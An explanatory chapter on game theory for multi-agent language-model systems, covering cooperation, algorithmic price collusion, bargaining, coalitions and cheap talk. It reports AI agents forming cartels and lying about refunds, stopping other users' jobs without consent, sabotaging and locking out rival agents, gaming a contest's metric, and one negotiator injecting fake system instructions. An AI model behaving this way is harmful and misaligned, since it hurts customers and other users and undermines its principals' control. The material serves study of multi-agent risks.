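In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied how messages affect cooperation when some moves are made in error. Copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 10 per cent of moves flipped at random. In one game without messages, two agents told only to maximise their payoffs stopped matching each other's moves, as tit-for-tat players do after an error, and by round 20 had settled into permanent defection. With messages, such agents could explain a defection and announce a return to cooperation. Their chance of cooperating again after both had defected was 22 per cent with messages, up from 9 per cent without.

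Messages had a different effect in a four-player game about a polluted orchard. Each round, an agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste for no reward. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two of the four had to clean to keep it from building up. When the experimenters told one agent to deceive the others and told the other three to be honest and kind, messages raised the deceiver's payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 per round and lowered each of the others' from 2.14 to 1.38. A victim in the prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating with the liar, but the honest agents in this game couldn't keep the liar from harvesting, and if they stopped cleaning they would lose their own apples too. The study used one small model and assigned the agents' personalities, so it is better evidence of how the games differ than of how often agents will deceive.

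### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested situations closer to everyday use, in which several people's agents share a budget, a calendar or an order. They compared teams in which each user had their own agent, free to message the others, with a single coordinator for everyone. The table shows results for two of Anthropic's models in three of the four settings. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the best possible. The third shows how often both an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up their slot got a new one.

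| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a specific request. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

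Little of this behaviour resembles the calculated defection of the prisoner's dilemma. On the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. The personal assistant that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases the request wasn't yet in its working text when it ordered. Some agents did act against others' interests. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so a good group score can hide a bad result for some users.

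The comparison also varies both information and goals. A coordinator sees every request and has the job of serving everyone, while a team's agents start with only their own user's request and no shared goal. The performance gap therefore reflects both scattered information and the lack of a shared goal, though the remedies suggest that the lack of a shared goal often mattered less. At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator's. For the personal assistants, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failures, compared with 46 per cent when they reran the same cases without the software.

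On the computing budget task, teams of four and eight agents outperformed the coordinator once they had a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value. This solution requires every user to accept the same ranking, which users from rival companies might have reason to refuse.

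## Collusion on prices

Agents for rival companies may refuse to share a budget, but they have a strong reason to cooperate on prices, at their customers' expense.

### Price competition in a single round

The standard model of price competition is named after Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician who described it in 1883. In the model, several sellers offer the same product and set their prices at the same time. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers that tie for the lowest price split the customers equally.

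Suppose three vending machines stand side by side. Each seller pays $1.50 a bottle, and 90 customers a day will buy one bottle each if it costs no more than $2.15. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 sells all 90 and earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60. The others then have the same reason to charge $2.13, and so on down to a cent above cost. If sellers can cut prices by any fraction of a cent, the only equilibrium price is equal to cost, even with two sellers.

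If the products differ a little, some customers stay with the more expensive seller, so the equilibrium price is somewhat above cost. Economists call prices above the one-round equilibrium "supracompetitive".

### Holding the monopoly price

Now suppose n sellers meet every day, with a discount factor of γ. They charge the monopoly price, the one that maximises their combined profit Π, and split that profit equally. If anyone undercuts, all of them charge cost forever after, which is grim trigger applied to prices. Staying at the monopoly price is worth Π/n per round, or Π/(n(1 − γ)) in total. Undercutting earns almost all of Π once and nothing afterwards. No seller gains by undercutting if

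Π/(n(1 − γ)) ≥ Π

which simplifies to γ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. It rises with n because each seller's share of the joint profit shrinks, while the reward for undercutting stays the same.

Software that changes prices daily easily meets this condition, because at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, tomorrow's profit is worth about 0.9999 times today's. Sellers are more likely to have difficulty noticing a price cut. If rivals take k rounds to notice, the undercutter earns Π in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes γᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Eight sellers who take seven rounds to notice need a discount factor of about 0.98. When prices are listed online, programs can check them constantly, which keeps k small.

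Like the folk theorem, this calculation shows that high prices can be stable, but it doesn't explain how sellers come to charge them. Sellers collude explicitly when they communicate and agree on prices, and tacitly when, without communicating, each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate against a cut. Sellers may also charge high prices because they haven't discovered that undercutting is profitable. A researcher can distinguish this from tacit collusion by making one seller cut its price and seeing whether the others punish it.

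### Q-learning sellers

Emilio Calvano and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on pairs of Q-learning programs selling slightly different products. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could see only past prices. After training, they typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over the one-round equilibrium.

The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its own price in response, and both returned to their earlier prices over the next several rounds. This retaliation usually made the first cut unprofitable. Collusion also weakened when the programs gave little weight to future profit, as the theory predicts.

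*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) summarises the main objections to treating this as a practical danger: such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, a typical pair needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to converge. The result also depends on the set-up. John Asker and colleagues found that telling Q-learners that customers buy less at higher prices can substantially change the prices they reach.

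One reply is that a company can train its program in a simulator before using it, although the simulated rival may not resemble the real one. Another comes from the German petrol stations mentioned in the first section. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software, and only after about a year. One would expect that delay if the programs had to learn. However, the researchers inferred adoption from changes in pricing behaviour and couldn't see which algorithms the stations used.

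### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid slow training because they already contain a good deal of knowledge about business. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in the same kind of market. Each copy received both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profit, and could write notes for its next turn. The copies couldn't exchange messages and weren't told that their rival was a program.

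Every prompt told the model to maximise long-run profit. One version added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", and another that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with each version, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability prompt led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. Models given the profitability prompt also said, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so the other prompt wasn't supplying missing knowledge.

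In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The table shows averages for the last 50 rounds, in a market where each unit costs 1 to make.

| | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| One-round equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, profitability prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 |

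After two years of progress in language models, GPT-5.2 still tended to collude, but less strongly than GPT-4 did with the same prompt. It captured about 43 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers reset GPT-4's runs to an earlier round and replaced its notes with a sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised its next price by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, and one about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Both replacements erased the model's notes, so that loss can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

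The evidence of punishment is weaker than for the Q-learners. With the profitability prompt, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by only about 1 cent in the next round. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but it is too mild to deter a seller that calculates its profits. The best undercut from the monopoly price is about 26 cents, which raises profit from 33.75 to about 41 for one round. At the estimated rate, the rival's response would cancel only about a third of that gain, even counting later rounds. The estimate comes from small cuts, and a large one might have provoked a harsher response. Still, the sellers seem to have kept prices high to avoid a price war that might not have followed. When the researchers paired a seller given the profitability prompt with one given the undercutting prompt, the second earned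 more.

Telling the sellers that early profit is better than late profit barely changed their prices. This is consistent with theory, because even fairly impatient sellers could collude in this market. Given the profits available, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor is at least (41.2 − 33.75)/(41.2 − 22.29), or about 0.39.

Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms came to specialise in different goods without exchanging messages.

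### What a private channel adds

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In round 1, one agent argued that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and offered to coordinate who served which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

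Without the channel, the agents used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching alone doesn't prove it, because sellers that compete until prices fall to cost also end up with identical prices. The level of the matched price matters more, but Anthropic doesn't report it. The agreed price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion.

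### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, runs a competition called Vending-Bench Arena. According to Futurism, each agent manages its own vending machine at the same location, and the agents can email each other. Customers almost always choose the cheapest machine, so the setting is close to Bertrand's model of price competition.

Several of Anthropic's Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, formed cartels there and deceived others, for example by lying about refunds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, partly explains this. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, which "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. In the single-player version of the test, Opus 4.8's final balance at the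 highest reasoning effort was $2,992, down from $10,937, partly because it fell for more scams.

Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the lying and the cartels disappeared once Anthropic removed the training. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one case it accepted an agreement and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent, and it frequently threatened price wars against sellers that broke such agreements. The removed training may have made cartels more common, but it can't be their only cause.

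Models differ in how readily they collude. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished behind both rivals in the Arena.

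Cartels can also collapse when members break the agreement. The $1.50 and $2.15 prices in the vending-machine example come from a later run, described in a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell below $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one. Opus 5 had also noted that price-fixing might violate American competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes.

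These models often knew they were in a simulation, and some used this to justify colluding. The runs therefore show that current models can organise a cartel without being told to, but they are weak evidence of how often the same models would do so with real customers.

### What prices alone can show

Outside a simulation, an investigator may have only a record of prices. Identical prices are weak evidence of collusion because competition can also produce them, and prices that rise together may reflect rising costs. To show that prices are above the competitive level, the investigator needs estimates of costs and demand. Even with those estimates, the investigator cannot tell from prices alone whether the sellers agreed on them or arrived at them independently.

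A price cut followed by retaliation is stronger evidence of collusion. But if the threat of retaliation works, nobody cuts prices, and the record will contain no retaliation.

Jason Hartline and colleagues proposed a test for collusion in 2024 based on regret, the measure from the section on learning. A vending-machine seller that stays at $2.15 earns $19.50 a day. Charging $2.14 would have earned it $57.60 against the same rivals' prices, so its regret is $38.10 a day. A seller that competes well should have little regret, but high regret could also mean that the seller is bad at setting prices. Low regret is therefore stronger evidence against this kind of collusion than high regret is for it.

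Prices can become high without threats. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved in 2025 that if one seller uses a no-regret learning rule and the other then chooses its pricing to do well against that rule, prices can approach monopoly levels even though neither program punishes the other. Investigators who look for retaliation would therefore not find it in such a case.

### Collusion without an agreement in law

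Competition law mostly targets agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". European Union law also forbids "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement, but it allows each firm to adapt independently to its rivals' prices. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. It doesn't ban high prices that separate programs reach independently.

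Agents that agree on a price floor by email are doing what human cartels do. It is less clear whether their owners are liable for an agreement they neither ordered nor knew about. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote. The warning shows how prosecutors may approach such cases, but it doesn't settle how courts will decide them.

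Tacit collusion between programs is even harder to prosecute. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in 2024 whether it would collude, the answer was no. Two shopkeepers could each rely on that answer, have GPT-4 set their prices using a prompt that emphasizes profit, and end up charging close to the monopoly price without any agreement.

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should ban certain pricing programs, such as those that punish rivals for cutting prices. Investigators could test a program by feeding it invented prices and watching how it responds. The Q-learning sellers would probably fail this test. The GPT-4 sellers might pass because they barely retaliated against price cuts, even though they charged prices above the competitive level.

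## Bargaining, alliances and open conflict

Sellers who agree to keep prices high still have to decide who gets which customers. As in most deals, both sides gain from agreeing, but each wants the terms that favour it.

### Dividing the gains

Suppose two companies' agents, A and B, are negotiating over a joint order that would earn 100 dollars. If the talks fail, A can earn 30 dollars elsewhere and B can earn 10. Both prefer a deal as long as A gets more than 30 and B more than 10, which leaves many possible splits. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls what a side gets beyond its walk-away payoff its surplus, and the sum of the two surpluses the pie, which here is 100 − 30 − 10 = 60 dollars.

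In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the two surpluses:

(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂)

where uᵢ is side i's utility from the agreement and dᵢ its utility if the talks fail. If utility equals money and A gets x, the product is (x − 30)(90 − x), which is highest at x = 60. A therefore gets 60 and B gets 40, so each gains 30. If A's alternative improved from 30 to 50, A would get 70.

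Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The agreement must be Pareto optimal. Sides in identical positions must get equal utility. Rescaling one side's utility must not change the agreement, and neither must removing options that the sides wouldn't have chosen. Nash's rule meets the scale condition because doubling all of B's utilities doubles every product, so the same agreement still has the highest product.

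Equal surpluses in utility needn't mean equal amounts of money. Suppose A and B are splitting 100, neither has an alternative, and B dislikes risk, so that its utility is the square root of the money it gets. The product of their utilities, x · √(100 − x), is highest when A's share x is about 67, which leaves B with about a third.

### Alternating offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled the haggling that Nash's solution leaves out. One agent proposes how to split a pie worth 1, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer and makes a counteroffer. They can continue for any number of rounds, but each round of delay multiplies the value of the pie by a discount factor d.

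Let x be the proposer's share in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes empty threats. An agent that rejects an offer becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth dx now. It will therefore accept dx but nothing less, and the proposer keeps the rest:

x = 1 − dx, so x = 1/(1 + d)

The first mover gets two thirds of the pie if d is 0.5 and 53 per cent if d is 0.9. As d approaches 1, the split approaches half each, which is also Nash's solution for two identical sides. If the agents have different discount factors, the first mover gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). A first mover with a factor of 0.95 gets 83 per cent against an opponent with 0.8, but if the factors are reversed, it gets only 21 per cent. In every case, the opponent accepts the first offer.

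In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) compared this theory with play in the GLEE Competition, where their rule-based program played 117,280 economic games against people, language models and other programs. Patience helped, but much less than the theory predicts. They estimate that when their program had a discount factor of 0.95, a typical AI opponent would accept 28 per cent of the money if its own factor was 0.8, and about 52 per cent if it lost nothing by waiting. Rubinstein's formula gives 17 and 100 per cent, although it assumes no last round and these games had one.

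Opponents also favoured even splits. In games with hidden information and no announced end, they accepted 83 per cent of opening offers of exactly half, but only 61 per cent of offers of 48 per cent. Half is a focal point, as Grand Central Station at noon is for people trying to meet in New York without having agreed on a place or time.

An agent that ignores such habits does badly. When Srivastava and Aqlan replayed thousands of games with a version of their program that used only equilibrium reasoning, its results fell by about 25 percentile points. Much of that drop depends on their model of how opponents would have responded. In replays where every response could be taken from the original records, the loss was 5 to 8 points, and a version that insisted on even splits lost about as much. The best version based its demands mainly on what earlier players had obtained and used equilibrium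 calculations to set limits.

### Why talks fail

In Rubinstein's model, both sides know everything relevant and any deal is final. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Two of his answers, private information and the inability to commit to a deal, apply to bargaining in general.

Suppose a buyer values a machine at 100. The seller's cost is either 20 or 80, with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The buyer can make one final offer. If it offers 80, the seller always accepts and the buyer gains 20. If it offers 20, the seller accepts half the time and the buyer gains 80, an average of 40. The buyer therefore offers 20, and when the seller's cost is 80, they miss a deal that would have created a gain of 20. The seller can't solve this by announcing that its cost is 80, because a seller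 with a cost of 20 would say the same.

A better bargaining procedure can't always solve it either. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and seller each privately know their own value for an item, and either might value it more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more, unless there is an outside subsidy.

A seller who claims to have high costs can make the claim more believable by delaying, since a seller with high costs has less to lose by waiting. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine language models negotiate 9,840 supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The models reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Delay reduced the possible gain by 21 to 34 per cent. The size of this loss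 depends on the discount factors in the prompts, which Liang and Xu treat as a stress test because real programs can exchange offers in seconds. A more practical problem is that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, though the strongest models never did.

Models may learn little from extra rounds of negotiation. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) reports that frontier models' beliefs about the other side didn't become more accurate over ten rounds. All 13 models tested earned less when the other side gave informative cues, partly because friendly cues led them to concede too much.

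Two sides can fail to reach a deal even when neither is hiding anything, because they can't commit to keeping it. Suppose companies A and B share a market worth 100 a year for two years. Either can start a price war, which costs each of them 10 and gives the winner the whole market from then on. A would win with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.2 next year, because B is growing.

- If A starts the war now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, and B expects 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30.
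- If A waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would leave A at most 30. That gives A at most 130.

A therefore starts the war. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 155 and B 45 over the two years, but B would have to leave A at least 55 next year, when B could do better by fighting. An enforceable contract would solve the problem.

### Language models as negotiators

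In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. Each employee had a budget of 100 dollars and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The models then traded without human intervention. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for research. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one market, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. People didn't seem to notice the disadvantage of having Haiku. They rated deals by the two models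 as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

A better model doesn't always get the larger share, however. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the developer mattered too. When a model negotiated against a copy of itself, the buyer got 40 per cent of the gain on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. The most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller against other companies' best models. The discount factor in each agent's prompt had the largest influence, as Rubinstein's model would suggest. A company can exploit this by telling its agent to bargain patiently even if the company is in a hurry.

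In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with 180,098 negotiations in which style mattered more. Participants had several days to refine their agents' prompts, whereas Project Deal's instructions came from interviews of under ten minutes. Agents with warm prompts did better overall because they reached more deals, though they earned less from each one. Agents with dominant prompts won larger shares but reached fewer deals. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent told to use "ruthless tactics", whose opponents routinely walked away.

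These are correlations between prompts and results, and the competition used only one underlying model, so other models may react differently to warmth. The agent that won the largest shares used a trick that bargaining theory doesn't cover. It sent messages disguised as system instructions, which led its opponents to reveal the offers they were planning and lose much of the advantage of keeping them private.

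Language models can already match trained people in some negotiations. Zhu and colleagues had business students negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. GPT-5 took 60 per cent of the value being divided in a negotiation over the price of a property. The students took 54 per cent in a negotiation over a job offer with several terms, a lead small enough to be chance. The students all came from one school, so other negotiators might do better or worse.

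Programs designed for one kind of negotiation may still beat general models. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) built a simulated freight market in which shippers and carriers bargained over prices before a matching procedure decided which deals went ahead. Nine language models lost to the two strongest specialised programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One model did badly because it kept running out of time, and all nine were small enough to run on a single workstation, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

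In the same market, negotiators' alternatives affected whether they reached a deal. One specialised program, which had learned by bargaining with one partner at a time, got a match as a carrier 62 per cent of the time in a balanced market but only 16 per cent when shippers were scarce, because the shippers had better offers from its rivals.

### Coalitions

With three or more agents, some can make a deal that leaves the others out. Coalitional game theory studies such deals without modelling the agents' individual moves. A coalitional game is a pair (N, v), where N is the set of players and the characteristic function v gives each group S a worth v(S), the total its members could secure together. In the standard version, members can divide that total however they like.

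Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of a parliament with 100 seats, in which party A has 45, B has 25, and C and D have 15 each. The parties vote on how to share 100 million dollars, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. A can win with any one other party, and B, C and D can win together without A. So a coalition's value, v(S), is 100 million dollars for these groups and any larger ones, and 0 for the rest.

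One way to divide the money is by what each party contributes. Imagine the parties joining a coalition one at a time in random order, with each receiving the worth it adds when it joins. A party's average over all possible orders is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of players and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i. A turns a losing coalition into a winning one if it joins second or third. If it joins first, 45 seats aren't enough, and if it joins last, the others have already won. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/2 of the money, or 50 million dollars. The other three each get 1/6. B's extra ten seats are worth nothing because they don't let it win with any partner that C or D couldn't also win with.

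Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only the Shapley value divides the full total among the players while meeting three conditions. Players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares. A player who adds to every group only what it could earn alone gets that amount. If two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

A fair division isn't necessarily a stable one. The core is the set of divisions x that no group can improve on by leaving:

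Σ xᵢ = v(N), and Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S) for every group S, where the second sum runs over the members of S

The parliament's core is empty. A and B could win together, so a division in the core would have to give them all 100 between them, leaving nothing for C and D. A and C could also win together, so B would get nothing either. A would then get everything, but B, C and D could win without A and share the 100 themselves.

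Any alliance is therefore open to a better offer. Suppose A and B agree to split the money 60–40. C can offer A 70 and keep 30. B can then offer C 40 and D 30 to join it, and keep 30 for itself. A can respond by offering D 50, and so on. An alliance may still form, but it needs more than the payoffs to hold it together, such as a binding contract, a deadline, a cost of changing partners or a reputation worth protecting.

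A different voting rule can make the alliance stable. If the proposal needed 80 votes, no group could win without both A and B, and the core would contain every division that gives everything to those two. The Shapley division, which is based on contributions, would give C and D 1/12 each, so it wouldn't be stable.

### Alliances that nobody enforces

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied alliances in a conquest game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to control two particular regions. They can negotiate in private and send troops to help each other, but nothing enforces their agreements. Because the first player to reach its goal wins alone, alliances can only be temporary.

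Alliances were still valuable. Language-model agents normally won 22.2 per cent of games, but only 12.3 per cent when they couldn't negotiate. Those told to deal with only one partner won 16.7 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance.

When O'Neill and colleagues told an agent to deceive others where necessary, the share of its negotiations that included a deceptive message rose from 21 to 83 per cent, and it won 32.7 per cent of games. Telling it to demand better terms or to seek more military help worked almost as well, and it won 30.9 per cent of games with either instruction. Its opponents had no such instructions and readily accepted what others proposed, so all three strategies might gain less against tougher players.

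People won about as often as the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nearly twice as often as the average agent. They promised troops in about 6 of every 100 deals, compared with about 38 for the agents. Breaking promises doesn't seem to explain success, since people kept 65 per cent of their agreements and Gemini kept 78 per cent.

How often agents turn on each other depends heavily on the setting. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, used AI to design games that would tempt players to misbehave, and told five models to play to win. The models attempted betrayal in 49.7 per cent of the games designed to invite it, and sabotage in 43.1 per cent. These rates show that the models will betray or sabotage others when it helps them win, but they don't measure how often the opportunity arises in ordinary work.

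### Three agents with conflicting instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents came into conflict without being told to win. Anthropic ran it after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It told three copies of the same Claude model to convert one Python program, each into a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, watching each group for up to four hours.

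With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, defended their own, and in some cases disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- force: one agent locked the others out;
- passivity: all but one gave up;
- truce: all of them agreed to stop or to settle the matter some other way;
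- no settlement.

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. But greater ability didn't simply make agents more peaceful, since some truces between Mythos agents came only after one had locked out the rest and then let them back in.

In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost and accepted the result.

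The fighting began largely because the agents mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, and they often made peace once they recognised the mistake. But understanding the situation didn't remove the conflict, because the program could still end up in only one language. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust program as the TypeScript version, so it evidently knew what its rival was trying to build.

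Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce without anything to enforce it, which suggests that inability to commit wasn't the main obstacle. If it had been, agents that understood each other would still have kept fighting, because any agent that stopped first risked losing the program. The Go and TypeScript agents also didn't resume fighting after they lost the contest. An agent that cared only about its own language might agree to a fair contest, since a one-in-three chance of success beats an endless fight, but once it had lost, it would have had every reason to start fighting again.

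Literal obedience best explains why some fights continued. Anthropic says that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating "in the name of their directive", while truces required agents to put their instructions aside, at least until a human could decide. All the models received the same kind of instructions, so they must have differed in how rigidly they followed them or in how well they understood the other agents. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling the agents about each other's instructions from the start. Most of the fighting should then disappear if misunderstanding was the main cause, but continue if obedience was.

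Agents that take their instructions less literally create a different problem. The agents that accepted the contest's result abandoned their instructions under an arrangement no user had approved.

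## Communication and deception

Agents form alliances, divide markets and settle fights by sending messages. Most of these messages don't commit the sender to anything, and sending them doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. Whether a listener should believe them depends on what the speaker would gain by lying.

### When talk carries information

Suppose user 1 in the congestion game announces that it will run C, the correct version. User 2 learns nothing from this, because user 1 wants user 2 to run C in either case and would say the same thing if it planned to run D. In the drivers' game, an announcement of "left" is believable, because a driver who planned to keep right would only cause a crash by saying "left".

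Shoham and Leyton-Brown call an announcement self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed does best by carrying it out, and self-revealing if the speaker would want to make it only when it is true. "Left" has both properties, and "I will run C" has neither.

An announcement can also give the speaker a reason to follow through without being evidence of what the speaker plans to do. In the textbook's version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each for a stag and 7 each if both hunt hare, while a lone hare hunter has no competition and gets 8. A hunter who says "stag" and is believed does best to hunt stag, for 9 instead of 8. But a hunter who has already settled on hare would also say "stag", to draw the other hunter away from the hares and get 8 instead of 7. In the earlier version of the game, a hare was worth 3 whatever the other hunter did, so a hare hunter had nothing to gain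 by lying.

Matching interests make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to say anything in particular. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium of this kind.

Messages can change how agents play for reasons the theory doesn't cover. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play four games for ten rounds each, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. The agents switched actions between rounds 18.9 per cent of the time with messages, compared with 63.8 per cent without them, and messages raised payoffs in every game, including the prisoner's dilemma. But the models played strangely without messages. In one of the games, cooperating is best whatever the other player does, yet in 591 of 600 pairs of agents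 running the model Qwen, both agents alternated between the two actions for all ten rounds. The messages may have helped mainly by stopping this alternation.

### How much a biased adviser can say

Often the speaker's interests match the listener's only in part. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case in 1982. Suppose a shop's agent knows how much storage a customer needs, a number ω that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The customer chooses an amount a and wants it to equal ω. The shop wants the customer to buy slightly more, ω + b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants:

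- customer: (a − ω)²
- shop: (a − ω − b)²

Suppose the agent wants the customer's estimate to be b = 0.1 above the truth. If the customer believed every number, the agent would add 0.1 to the truth. A customer who knew this would subtract 0.1, so the agent would add 0.2, and so on. Exact reports therefore can't be part of an equilibrium.

The agent can still convey something with two vague messages, "low" and "high", divided at some point t. A customer who hears "low" buys the average of the low needs, t/2, and one who hears "high" buys (1 + t)/2. At the dividing point, the agent must be indifferent between the messages, so the amount it wants there has to lie halfway between the two purchases:

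t + 0.1 = ½ · [t/2 + (1 + t)/2]

This gives t = 0.3, so the customer buys either 0.15 or 0.65. An agent that sees a need of 0.3 wants to sell 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts. The agent prefers to say "low" when the need is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so it never gains by lying.

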